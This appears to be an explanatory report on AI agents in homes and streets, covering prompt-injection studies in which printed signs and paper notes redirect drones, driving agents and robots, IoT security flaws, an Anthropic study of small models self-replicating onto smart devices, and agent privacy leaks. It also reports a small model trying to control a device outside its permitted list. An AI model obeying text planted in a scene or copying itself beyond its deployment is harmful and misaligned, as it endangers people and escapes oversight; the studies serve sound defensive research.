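The researchers suggest that a more practical way to detect falls would be for a sensitive physical sensor, such as radar, to raise the alarm and a multimodal model to remove false alarms. In this benchmark, however, the models would have failed as filters, because none approved the alert for the only real fall. Physical sensors such as radar also affect privacy.

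### Signs that redirect drones and vehicles

A vision-language model can read text in a picture, so a sign in front of a camera can affect the model's behavior. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used misleading signs to redirect drones, driving agents and a small robotic car. These are ambient injections made deliberately by an attacker. UC Santa Cruz (2026), where much of the team works, calls them environmental indirect prompt injection attacks.

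The researchers tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight InternVL2.5 8B. A drone making an emergency landing had to choose an empty rooftop over a crowded one. DriveLM, a driving agent, had to choose a safe manoeuvre in traffic, such as braking for pedestrians. CloudTrack, a drone tracking system, had to find a police car without mistaking a civilian car for it. The robotic car had to stop behind an obstacle.

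The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The figures for the first three tasks come from images that the researchers did not use to design the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Drone tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
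| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign to the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The columns without a sign show how often each model makes the same mistake unprompted. InternVL chose the attacker's driving action in a third of the images with no sign, and adding the sign raised that by only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes without a sign but was much easier to redirect with one. Burbano and colleagues think this is because GPT-4o reads text in images better, which would mean that a useful ability also makes it more vulnerable.

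The robotic car provides the most direct evidence. The researchers printed the signs and photographed them with the car's camera in varied lighting. In one example, GPT-4o recognised that the car could hit something if it moved forward, but still told it to proceed because the sign suggested this was safe. In a separate flight simulation, the drone always chose the safer roof when there was no sign, but chose the hazardous one in 92% of runs when the sign was present.

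These rates apply to a well-prepared attacker. Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the vehicle's task and the developer's instructions to the model, and can test signs on the model in advance. They designed the signs with a computer search, and some simpler signs failed. An ordinary poster that happened to contain a command would probably succeed much less often.

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a less informed attacker, who does not know what the user will ask. In simulated streets and rooms, success rates ranged from 16% to 98% across ten older models and three tasks (answering questions, planning and navigation). On a real ground vehicle, they ranged from 80% to 98% across six models. The study counted an attack as successful whenever the target word appeared in the model's output, which is easier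 to achieve than making the vehicle take a wrong route.

The attack worked less well from a distance or at an angle. Against GPT-4o, its success rate fell from 93% at one metre to 36% at five metres, and to 12% when the camera viewed the text from 60 degrees to the side. Darkness hindered the attack less, with success rates of 55% to 97% at night.

### Notes and labels around household robots

A paper note on a kitchen table can also mislead a model that plans a robot's actions from written or spoken instructions. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) asked models to plan how a robot arm should sort fruit and vegetables into baskets. They placed a paper note in the scene and ran 5,670 trials on still photographs, so no robot carried out the plans. Attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with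 Qwen3-VL-32B. A harmless note never changed the result.

Notes that claimed authority over the robot succeeded most often, while notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model mentioned the note in its explanation, so it had read the text correctly but wrongly treated it as an order. Attacks succeeded less often against Qwen, but when they failed, its explanation usually did not mention the note, so Qwen may have overlooked the note rather than rejected it. Samarakoon and colleagues warn that a more noticeable note might work better.

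A clearer command did not always help either. Attacks on Gemini succeeded 41% of the time when the operator stated the full sorting rule, compared with 21% when the operator named only the destination. The researchers suggest this is because the note can overwrite an explicit rule.

Smart glasses raise a related risk, although their model advises a person rather than controlling a machine. For *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) printed misleading text, placed it in real rooms and took more than 200 photographs with Meta glasses. They tested 12 models on six tasks, including finding an exit and judging whether the way ahead was safe.

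The results varied so much by task that no single success rate describes a model. Gemini 3 Flash was never fooled about safety, but gave the wrong exit direction in 54% of cases and a negatively biased description of a person in 92%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was never fooled about the exit, but misjudged safety in 23% of cases. Qwen3-VL-235B failed every time on both the exit and safety tasks.

Text can also mislead a robot without being an instruction. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, placed a sticker bearing an object's name in a simulated home. The robot used CLIP, a model that matches pictures to words, to recognise the object it had to fetch. It picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 episodes, usually the sticker. In three episodes it picked up a knife in front of the sticker.

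This is a labelling error in a narrower vision system, and a defence against injected commands might not prevent it. The result also depends on how the experiment was designed. The researchers added CLIP because the robot's original object detector was not susceptible to this kind of text. They selected the 59 episodes from 1,199 because the robot could complete all or nearly all of the task in them without an attack.

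When several robots share a planner, malicious text in one robot's observations can affect the others. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tested this in a simulated kitchen where one model call chose every robot's actions. Giving each robot its own call reduced the attacker's success but did not remove the risk. The researchers inserted the text directly instead of having a camera read it, so their success rates are an upper limit for attacks that rely on a camera.

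### What it costs to ignore text

The simplest defence is to hide all text from the model. Samarakoon and colleagues used software to find text in each photograph and cover it, and no attack succeeded in 5,400 trials. They also tested two defences that leave the text visible:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Tell the model to ignore instructions in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
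| Ask the model to check its plan in a separate call | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Cover all text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the defences made the robot worse at sorting fruit, but that task did not require reading. A robot that fetches medicine has to read the label, so covering the text would make it useless or dangerous. As in PromptShield-Home, discarding information can prevent wrong actions but also remove what the system needs to act correctly.

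Li and colleagues tried blurring only suspicious text, using a defence they describe as a prototype. A language model scores how likely each piece of text is to be a malicious instruction, and the software blurs anything above a threshold. On the safety task, the success rate of attacks fell from 100% to 15% for Qwen3-VL-235B and from 62% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4. A rate of 23% is still high for someone who relies on the glasses to avoid stairs. Ling and colleagues also found that selective filters preserved more useful text than covering everything but let more attacks through.

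Burbano and colleagues discuss filters, safety training and mathematically provable defences, but did not test any of them against their signs. The other studies measured the success rates of defences using attacks the researchers had already prepared. An attacker who knew about a filter could try to write text that it would miss.

### The living room and the street

An attacker first needs access to the living room. Iranmanesh and Liu assume a visitor or insider who can leave a sticker on a table. An attacker using sound needs less access, and a broadcast can reach thousands of homes at once. Once a written instruction is in the room, the short distances help the attacker. In Li and colleagues' tests, attacks on Qwen3-VL-235B succeeded 67% of the time at 1 metre and 29% at 2.5 metres.

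Anyone on a street can stand in view of a camera. Burbano and colleagues note that an attacker could use a removable display and take the evidence away afterwards. But the attacker has less control over distance and angle, and a moving vehicle's camera may capture the sign only briefly. The attack also requires a model that reads and acts on text, so it would not work on a junction detector that only counts cars.

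Homes and public streets differ most in who may give an agent orders. A household has few residents, so its agent could accept commands only from people it recognises. Burbano and colleagues consider this workable for a smart speaker but not on a public street, where a vehicle may have to obey a road worker it doesn't recognise. Street signs and roadworks notices also carry real authority, so a driving agent cannot treat all text as information only. A home agent could do so with little loss, because it may need to read a recipe or a medicine label but rarely needs to treat the text as a command.

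Even if an agent could recognise residents, it would still face the common problem of telling whether they are speaking to it. A resident has the right to command the agent, but might say "turn that off" to a child.

None of these studies tested Alexa+, Gemini for Home or a working city system. Many of the models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may respond differently. But greater ability alone does not reliably protect a model, since Li and colleagues found that larger models were generally easier to mislead.

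## What do ordinary flaws in devices and cloud services expose?

Ordinary flaws in devices and cloud services have exposed live video, microphone audio, home floor plans and weeks of recorded street footage. In each case, a server accepted the wrong person's credentials, a camera required no password, or someone misused a valid login. None of these exposures required tricking an AI model.

Most of the equipment in these cases consisted of ordinary connected devices, some with a built-in detector for a narrow task. The cases therefore reveal little about how language-model agents behave, but they show the condition of the devices and services that households and cities may connect to agents.

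| Cause | Case | What it exposed | What would address it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authentication | Flock Condor street cameras | Live video, a month of recordings, settings | Requiring a login |
| No check on who owns a device | DJI Romo robot vacuums | Cameras, microphones, floor plans | Checking ownership on the server |
| Unpatched software | SharkNinja robot vacuums | Cameras, home maps, Wi-Fi passwords | A fix from the company |
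| Excessive collection (disputed) | LG televisions | Viewing habits, alleged audio transcripts | Collecting less |
| Misuse by authorised staff | Police officers and Flock employees | People's movements and private moments | Narrower access and audits |

### One owner's login and 7,000 vacuums

*One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, who wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, then extracted the security token that proved he owned that one machine. The servers responded as if he owned nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

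The token was genuine, but DJI's servers checked only who was connecting (authentication), not what that person was allowed to access (authorisation). Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that the same credentials gave access to camera feeds, microphone audio, maps and status data from the other machines. A stronger password would not have protected their owners, because Azdoufal never needed their passwords.

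PetaPixel's *Someone Remotely Accessed the Cameras in 7,000 DJI Robot Vacuums* (2026) credits The Verge with breaking the story in February 2026. Azdoufal had taken the findings to The Verge, which contacted DJI. DJI told Popular Science it had resolved the issue, but TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* reported that the flaw was not fully fixed and that DJI was still patching it. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* describes a remaining concern after the first updates, that someone could view video without the security PIN. It also reports that DJI paid Azdoufal $30,000 but doesn't make clear which discovery earned the reward.

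Most of this coverage draws on The Verge's reporting, so the number of articles adds little confirmation. DJI's patches are better evidence that the flaw was real. The 7,000 figure is the number of devices the flaw made accessible, and Azdoufal reported the flaw instead of exploiting it.

An AI assistant helped to find the flaw but did not cause it. A notice from Azerbaijan's government computer emergency team, *A simple attack method provided access to thousands of DJI Romo robovacs*, identifies the assistant as Anthropic's Claude Code. Lichtenberg argues that such tools help people with less technical knowledge discover and exploit flaws. That is plausible, but this case is weak evidence for it because it involved a software engineer.

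### Flaws that an owner cannot patch

Mirchandani (2026), in *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk*, reported that SharkNinja, another robot vacuum maker, had an unpatched cloud flaw in July 2026 that affected millions of devices. The flaw could give attackers access to vacuum cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords. This is not evidence that anyone broke into those homes.

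Exposed camera feeds, Wi-Fi passwords and floor plans put a household at risk for different lengths of time. An attacker can watch a camera only until someone fixes the flaw. A stolen Wi-Fi password works until the household changes it, although the attacker normally has to be near the home to use it. A copied floor plan stays accurate until someone alters the building.

Owners can update the software on a device, but only the company can fix a flaw in its cloud service. Until it does, owners can protect themselves mainly by disconnecting the vacuum, which means losing its remote features. The speed of a fix depends partly on whether the person who finds the flaw can reach someone at the company who will deal with it.

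For three years, Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, has examined whether smart home manufacturers make it easy to report security flaws. For *Some smart home companies still lag on security basics* (Higginbotham, 2026), it searched for a security contact at each of 80 manufacturers and sent them all a questionnaire. It found an easy way to report a flaw at 84% of them. Two-thirds had a formal vulnerability disclosure programme, which sets out how researchers can report a problem and what the company will do about it, and the other 27 had none.

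Higginbotham lists 11 companies without a dedicated security contact, including the lock maker Lockly and the television maker Vizio, which also lacked one in both earlier surveys. The figures do not quite agree, since 11 out of 80 would leave 86% with a contact. A year earlier, ten out of 75 companies lacked one, so the share has barely changed. Two other companies have added a contact since 2025, possibly because of new EU reporting duties.

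The sharpest change was in the number of companies that replied, which fell from 52 the year before to 25. Consumer Reports filled in some of the missing answers from published disclosure programmes, but these are only promises about how a company will handle reports of flaws.

The survey measures whether companies are prepared to receive reports of flaws, not how many flaws their products have. A company with a well-run reporting page could still sell an insecure camera. Responding quickly matters more now because, as Higginbotham notes, AI is shortening the time between the report of a vulnerability and its exploitation.

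### What LG's televisions collect

A device can also expose a household when it works as designed. In September 2026 the technology channels Gamers Nexus and Level1Techs, working with independent security researchers, presented an investigation of the software and network traffic of LG televisions. They said they had found extensive data collection, including audio transcripts and information about other devices on the home network, according to *LG Pushes Back on Claims That Its Smart TVs Are Spying* (Clarke, 2026).

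TechSpot's *LG accused of tracking its smart TV users* adds that LG tracked viewing habits with automatic content recognition (ACR), a narrow system that identifies what a television is playing. None of these allegations depends on an AI agent.

LG denied that its televisions continuously record conversations and said that voice processing starts only when a user activates it, according to *Is your LG TV spying on you?* (Sood, 2026). LG also said that ACR relies on audio fingerprinting and does not record the screen or conversations. An audio fingerprint is a compact code computed from a sound. Software can compare it with the codes of known programmes.

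Slashdot's *LG Responds to TV Spying Allegations* (2026) also reports LG's claims that the television detects its wake word locally and that users can choose whether to enable ACR, voice recognition and interest-based advertising. *LG denies accusations of smart TVs continuously recording its users* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company calling user privacy a "fundamental principle" of its products. The investigators then challenged LG's response, according to *Following a damning report, LG releases a 2000-word statement* (Svetlik, 2026).

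LG denies continuous recording, while its critics point to logs of ambient sound that the researchers found on the televisions. Both could be right if ordinary conversation sometimes triggers a television's wake-word detection and the television saves what follows. An independent laboratory could test this by playing scripted speech near several televisions, with the voice features on and then off, and checking which words the televisions saved and whether they sent any outside the home.

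Even if LG is right about the microphone, its reply does not settle the question of consent. Sood asks whether buyers understand what they are accepting when they set up a television. One person usually presses the button to accept, but the television may then collect data on what everyone in the household watches.

### Street cameras without a password

Flock Safety sells cameras to US police forces and other customers. Most of its cameras read number plates, but its Condor model pans, tilts and zooms to follow people. 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* found that Flock had left the live feeds and control panels of at least 60 Condor cameras accessible on the internet without a username or password.

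The technologist Benn Jordan discovered the exposure and shared it with the security researcher Jon Gaines. They had found many of the cameras through a search engine for internet-connected devices. A 404 Media reporter then stood at a junction in Bakersfield, California, and watched the live stream of that corner on a phone. The basic finding is unusually solid because the reporter could compare the feed with the street.

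Visitors to the control panels could watch live video, download 30 days of recordings, read log files, run diagnostics and change settings. WPTV's *Flock Safety exposed live police camera feeds in internet data breach* reports that they could also delete video. The flaw therefore threatened the confidentiality of the footage and its integrity and availability as possible evidence.

Automatic tracking made the exposure worse. A Condor camera can zoom in on a face and keep the person in view without an operator, whereas a fixed wide-angle camera might record a distant passer-by as a small, blurred figure. In Brookhaven, Georgia, 404 Media watched one camera zoom in on a man on rollerblades and follow him along a path. Minutes later he appeared on another exposed camera further down. The picture was sharp enough to show what he was watching on his phone.

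The month of recordings could also reveal someone's routine. Jordan told WPTV that a viewer could learn that a particular woman walked alone on a forest trail at 7 p.m. Jordan also identified specific people by combining footage from the feeds with publicly available investigation tools. The tracking software was a narrow vision system, and the people watching the feeds did the rest of the analysis.

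Flock confirmed the exposure but disputed its extent. In an email to police departments, it said a small number of cameras had been part of a standard test of compatibility with mobile phone networks. It said it had promptly corrected the problem, which it called a "limited, isolated configuration issue". Flock also called Jordan's claims inaccurate, and its chief executive described critics of the company's security as activists attacking Flock and the police.

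Reports also differ on the number of exposed cameras. The Next Web's *Flock’s surveillance cameras are spreading fast across the US* (2026) reports 70 or more and dates the discovery to December 2025. Either count is small compared with the more than 100,000 number-plate readers on US roads, most of them Flock's, and the exposure did not extend to those readers. The exposed cameras were filming real streets and playgrounds, whatever Flock was testing.

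### Misuse by people with a valid login

A password would have kept strangers out of the Condor feeds, but it would not stop misuse by an officer who has the password. The Next Web, citing 404 Media, reports that officers have used Flock dozens of times to track former partners and other private individuals. Flock counts 15 incidents of abuse and credits its accountability features with exposing them.

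The two totals may use different definitions, and both include only detected misuse. The Next Web reports that victims often learned of the misuse only by looking up their own number plate on an independent website, which suggests that people under surveillance cannot rely on being officially notified.

An operator's employees can also misuse their access. According to one report that The Next Web cites, Flock staff watched children at a community centre's swimming pool and used the feed in a sales demonstration. Stronger encryption or a software patch would not have prevented this, because the staff already had access. A city could reduce the risk by limiting who can view each camera's feed, requiring a reason for every search and having someone outside the department review the logs.

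Some disputed uses are hard to classify as either a security breach or misuse. In Denver, the American Civil Liberties Union found that local officers had run more than 1,400 searches on behalf of the US immigration enforcement agency. The officers had access to the system, so this was not a security breach, and whether it was misuse depends on the rules that governed the sharing. Still, for a driver who accepted the cameras as a way to find stolen cars, immigration enforcement is a very different use of the data.

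### Could AI models spread from device to device?

Attackers can also hijack insecure devices and use them as computers. A network of hijacked machines is called a botnet. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a botnet called Kimwolf, which infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes.

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic warned that an AI model might one day spread in a similar way. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes a worm that could carry a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run the model on infected devices. Such a worm could work out how to use an unfamiliar device, while ordinary malware would need new code from its author.

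The researchers tested parts of this process separately. Some details in the table come from Stanciuc and from Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*.

| Test | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Run a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 cheap TV boxes | The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second | A 100-token reply would take over four minutes |
| Get a model running on nine types of hardware | A 9-billion-parameter model managed eight | This is only one step of replication |
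| Spread across eight emulated Android devices | GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials | The devices required no authentication |

Models with up to 30 billion parameters (a rough measure of size) could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, which did combine them, is larger. The tests therefore did not show a model that was both small enough for the TV boxes and able to complete the whole process.

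The third test also made the break-in easy. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. Saxton quotes them as calling the results an upper bound and saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

If small models keep improving at their historical rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026, and write that small replicators may be possible soon after. A model that matched GLM-5.2 on this simplified test would still have to break into devices that have some protection, which is harder.

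The researchers also expect such a worm to spread slowly, doubling in number over days. If it started on one device and doubled every three days without interruption, it would need about nine weeks to reach two million. According to Stanciuc, a network as large as Kimwolf would have only about as much computing power as 40 high-end Nvidia chips. Internet providers could also detect the large files that a spreading model would send between devices that rarely communicate, but there would be no central server to shut down.

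Outside coverage has been cautious. Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report saying that the experiment met significant challenges, and Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat "less novel than it seems". Kimwolf supports that view, since it spread without a model on each device. Zhou and Freeman's advice is also familiar. In ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), Anthropic recommends making systems harder to infect, while preparing for replicators that nobody can fully remove. Closing an open device would help against worms with or without a model.

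### What an agent adds to an old flaw

An agent can make the same flaws more damaging, first by combining data. The DJI flaw exposed one type of device in each home. If a server mishandled the credentials of an agent connected through Google's Home MCP as DJI's did, an intruder could combine camera clips with door and thermostat records, and with the calendar if the agent could read it. Lichtenberg imagines an AI agent controlling a whole community's cameras. Nobody has demonstrated that, but a single home agent already combines records that used to be in separate apps.

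**Search** makes a large archive useful to an intruder. If the 60 Condor cameras recorded continuously, their 30-day archives held 43,200 hours of video, or almost five years, which nobody could have watched in full before the company closed the flaw. Flock's number-plate system, which is a search tool rather than an agent, already lets an officer describe a car in ordinary words, down to a bumper sticker, and find matches in seconds. An agent could use those results to choose the next search, and so reconstruct a person's movements over a week from one vague description.

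An agent's ability to act changes the harm an error can cause, even when nobody has broken in. The Next Web reports that police have stopped drivers because a license plate reader misread a zero as the letter O. An officer can still check the plate before acting, whereas an agent might pass the error straight to another system. In a harmless domestic example from Saxton, a model with one billion parameters, running on a cheap home computer, had a list of three devices it was allowed to control. It followed its written rules, then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One evening's test of a very small model can't show how often this happens, but ordinary code could have rejected the command by checking the list.

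An intruder who controls an agent can also leave something behind, such as a household automation that the intruder told the agent to write. When a company repairs a flaw like DJI's, the intruder loses access, but the household would still have to find and delete the automation.

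## What can an agent reveal when nobody attacks it?

An agent can reveal its user's health problems, family plans and habits while correctly doing what the user asked. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot with OpenClaw, an agent that householders can connect to Google Home. The pilot found 87 privacy failures in 240 steps, and in 67 of those steps the agent also completed its task. When asked to send out the itinerary for a family reunion, it told a vendor and the family group about relatives' health needs, a separation and a planned proposal.

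Agents leak private information in ordinary use, without anyone planting an instruction, when they include more detail than a task needs, bring up a memory in the wrong setting, or pass information to someone else's agent. Even when an agent leaves a fact out, it can give the recipient enough clues to work it out.

### Contextual integrity and one reminder

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity judges a disclosure by the norms of the setting the information came from. It describes each flow of information by five parameters: sender, recipient, subject (the person the information is about), information type and transmission principle. The transmission principle sets the terms on which the information passes, such as consent, confidentiality or a stated purpose.

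Suppose the tenant of the shared flat takes epilepsy medicine every evening, and the flatmate has agreed to check that the tenant doesn't forget. The visiting friend knows nothing about the epilepsy. At eight o'clock the speaker announces that the medicine is due, and names it.

| Parameter | Flatmate hears it | Friend hears it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Home assistant | Home assistant |
| Recipient | Flatmate | Visiting friend |
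| Subject | Tenant | Tenant |
| Information type | Name of the medicine, time of the dose | Name of the medicine, time of the dose |
| Transmission principle | The tenant asked the flatmate to help | None; the friend is simply in the room |
| **Verdict** | **Proper** | **Improper** |

The words are identical in both cases, so the assistant could not tell them apart using a list of sensitive topics. It could avoid the problem by sending the reminder to the tenant's phone, which changes the recipient, or by announcing only "your eight o'clock reminder", which changes the information type. The disclosure can also become proper if circumstances change. If the tenant has a seizure while the flatmate is out, the friend needs to know about the medicine.

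### Answers that contain too much

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built AgentCIScope to test whether agents overshare when they carry out real tool calls. It has 936 tasks in 11 applications, including Gmail, a calendar, WhatsApp and travel booking sites. An agent could complete every task without the protected details, which were not requested in any instruction. The researchers tested 12 agents built from eight models and four frameworks (the software that runs the model and its tools).

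Every agent completed at least 93% of the tasks, but the share in which it leaked something ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's framework. These rates don't represent typical use, because the researchers kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak and worded the instructions to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing. The comparison between agents is more informative. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks in OpenClaw, 11 percentage points more than in Claude Code, so a householder can't judge an agent by its model alone.

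The agents protected official identifiers much better than everyday details. On average, they leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. This matters in a home because a holiday booking can show when the building will be empty. Calendar contents leaked more often than those of any other application, and home assistants routinely read calendars.

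*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely reason for this pattern. The paper's agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed on just 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, but 42.9% of facts that only looked relevant and 35.7% of private details attached to a useful fact. For example, someone arranging a meeting needs to know that a colleague is busy from 10 to 11, but not that the colleague is seeing a doctor.

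Small leak rates add up when an agent handles one task after another. Staab and colleagues' main benchmark, PrivacyBench, has 5,873 tasks in 986 sequences of about six, with new emails and calendar entries arriving between tasks. The best of six models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, avoided leaks in 89.5% of tasks but in only 52.9% of whole sequences, close to the 51% expected if errors were independent (0.895⁶). The weakest, Kimi K2, avoided leaks in 13.0% of sequences. PrivacyBench places sensitive facts next to useful ones by design, so an ordinary day would offer fewer chances to leak.

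A general instruction to protect privacy barely helped. It changed the share of leak-free tasks by at most 3.2 percentage points, and made Gemini 3.8 Flash slightly worse. PrivacyFlow, the researchers' own defence, makes the agent plan before it acts:

1. The agent lists each piece of information it expects to use, with its subject, origin and original purpose.
2. It estimates what each recipient already knows and could infer from the new information.
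3. It checks each flow against the norms of the original setting.
4. It then carries out a reduced version of the plan, blocks it or asks the user.

With PrivacyFlow, the models completed between 58.8% and 81.7% of sequences without a leak. The extra planning made Gemini 3.8 Flash take 3.9 times as long. Some models also became less useful. DeepSeek V3.2's average task score, for example, fell from 0.90 to 0.72. The agent can still depart from the plan because PrivacyFlow only guides it, whereas other designs enforce limits on data flow in code.

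### What a recipient can work out

Removing a sensitive fact does not help if the recipient can work it out. In one of Staab and colleagues' examples, an agent replaced a diagnosis with "medical hardship" but sent it to a hospital's billing department, which could look up the patient's records. In another, an agenda left out a confidential audit but included references to procedural deviations and remedies, which revealed the audit to the manager under review.

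Such failures were less common than plain oversharing. Of 200 failed tasks examined under PrivacyFlow, 23 involved inference or a misjudged setting, and in 101 the agent chose more revealing content than it needed. Inferences are harder to catch, though, because a filter that searches for the secret itself finds nothing.

Photographs contain many clues to private information. *MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) gave agents tasks in which sharing a particular image was proper in one setting and improper in another. In the improper settings, GPT-4o leaked sensitive visual information in 90.4% of cases and sensitive text in 43.7%. GPT-4o is an old model, and GPT-5 was more balanced. The result still matters for home cameras, because a clip sent to show that a parcel has arrived may also show who was at the door.

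### Memory that several people share

Long-term memory can carry a fact from one setting into another. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes a user who tells an assistant about a health problem to get advice, and the assistant later draws on it in an email to a colleague. Memory systems often retrieve whatever seems relevant to the current request. The paper argues that they should also store the limits that applied when the user shared the fact, and enforce them later. Users can't easily prevent this themselves. According to *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), studies of ChatGPT's memory find that people like being remembered but don't fully know what it stores.

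An assistant shared by several people also has to keep track of whose information it stores. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were designed around one person but came to involve others. The usual chat format labels all human input as coming from a single "user", so an assistant may treat a visitor's remark as the owner's words or show one person's stored data to another.

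PiSAs measures such leaks between users of one system. Its 265 scenarios involve teams making decisions such as who should take on a job or whether a patient can go home. Each fact has two labels, one for whether the task requires it and one for who may see it. The researchers tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, in three layouts. All the users cooperated and nobody attacked the system. The table gives averages across the eight models.

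| Layout | Inappropriate facts used or passed on | Restricted facts exposed to the wrong user | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 36.8% | 100% | 71.9% |
| One agent each, with a coordinator | 26.4% | 15.3% | 48.9% |
| One agent each, in direct contact | 19.0% | 16.3% | 53.4% |

The 100% exposure rate is true by definition, since Gupta and colleagues count every restricted fact as exposed when all users talk to one agent that knows everything. A household speaker with one memory most closely matches this setup. Giving each person a separate agent reduced leaks, but largely because the agents shared less information overall, so they also completed fewer tasks.

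The researchers then gave separate agents running GPT-5.6 Sol both private and shared memories. The agents gathered more of the facts they needed and leaked less in messages to one another. But the total share of restricted facts exposed to the wrong user rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on the privacy instructions, because the leaks had moved from the messages to the shared memory. In a home, an assistant could likewise store a fact that nobody says aloud and reveal it when someone else asks a related question.

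A smart speaker in a living room also talks to everyone present. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde et al., 2026) tested a similar situation with 562 invented workplace group chats, in which an assistant answers on behalf of one member. GPT-5.5 leaked private information in 14.2% of replies to one person and 26.7% of replies to a group, even though it was given a note on who should not receive the information. Five smaller models leaked in 57% to 70% of group replies. Households might choose such models because they can run locally, which keeps conversations away from the manufacturer, but these models may be more likely to reveal private information to other people in the room.

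### Does disclosure spread between agents?

Agents that read one another's messages may also copy one another's indiscretions. Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026), in *Got a Secret?*, simulated a social network on which 2,533 agents posted for 25 simulated days. Each agent ran on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or GPT-5-nano, and had a profile of an invented human owner with about 97 details. Without any attacker, roughly 2,500 of the 111,209 posts and replies revealed something from a profile. A reply leaked 12.8% of the time when it followed a leaking reply and 1.6% of the time when it followed a clean one, an eightfold difference. (The paper's introduction gives the difference as 5.1-fold without explaining why.)

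Priyanshu and colleagues call this social contagion, but the topic of a thread could explain part of it. Leak rates ranged from under 2% in some technical communities to over 16% in the introductions community. Two neighbouring replies in an introductions thread are both likely to contain personal details, even if neither agent influenced the other.

In a second experiment, the researchers froze the network and let one agent at a time use it, for 7,000 runs across seven models. In four of the five versions, they had planted popular posts in which agents chatted about their owners, so this was not ordinary use. An instruction to keep owners' details private reduced the number of leaking posts from 2,296 to 482 for GPT-5, but only from 2,624 to 2,102 for GPT-4o.

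Home agents do not normally post on social networks. A more relevant example would be two families' agents arranging a school run, where one mentions a child's therapy appointment and the other shares something similarly private. The simulation makes that plausible but provides little evidence of how often it would happen.

### Facts about several people at once

Much of what a home assistant stores concerns more than one person. Releasing a shared calendar, a doorbell clip or a group photograph can expose people who never agreed to it, a problem known as interdependent privacy. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families recognise this problem, using nine questions about each of 97 invented scenarios.

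Six of the eight models recognised in more than 90% of answers that the data belonged to several people. But Llama 3.1 70B correctly identified the others affected only about 80% of the time, and the other seven models did so less than 74% of the time. When asked whether sharing would be appropriate, the two largest Qwen models gave the expected answer 91% to 96% of the time, and five of the others did so 60% to 77% of the time.

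These last scores are weak evidence of judgement, because the expected answer was always no. A model that rejected every disclosure would score 100%, much as a system that never acted did well in PromptShield-Home. The co-ownership question has the same flaw, since its answer was always yes. Wang and Zhang's paired scenarios avoid this by including cases where the agent should share. IDP-Bench also consists only of questions, and a model that can explain why a photograph is private may still attach it to an email.

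### From the office to the family

Most of this evidence comes from invented workplaces. PiSAs and MuPPET are set entirely at work, AgentCIScope mainly uses office and travel applications, and *Got a Secret?* takes place on a simulated network. PrivacyBench and IDP-Bench include more domestic situations, but their people are also invented. Agents in homes probably also pass on private details along with useful facts, since this happened across many models and tasks, but the percentages measured in these studies do not apply to homes.

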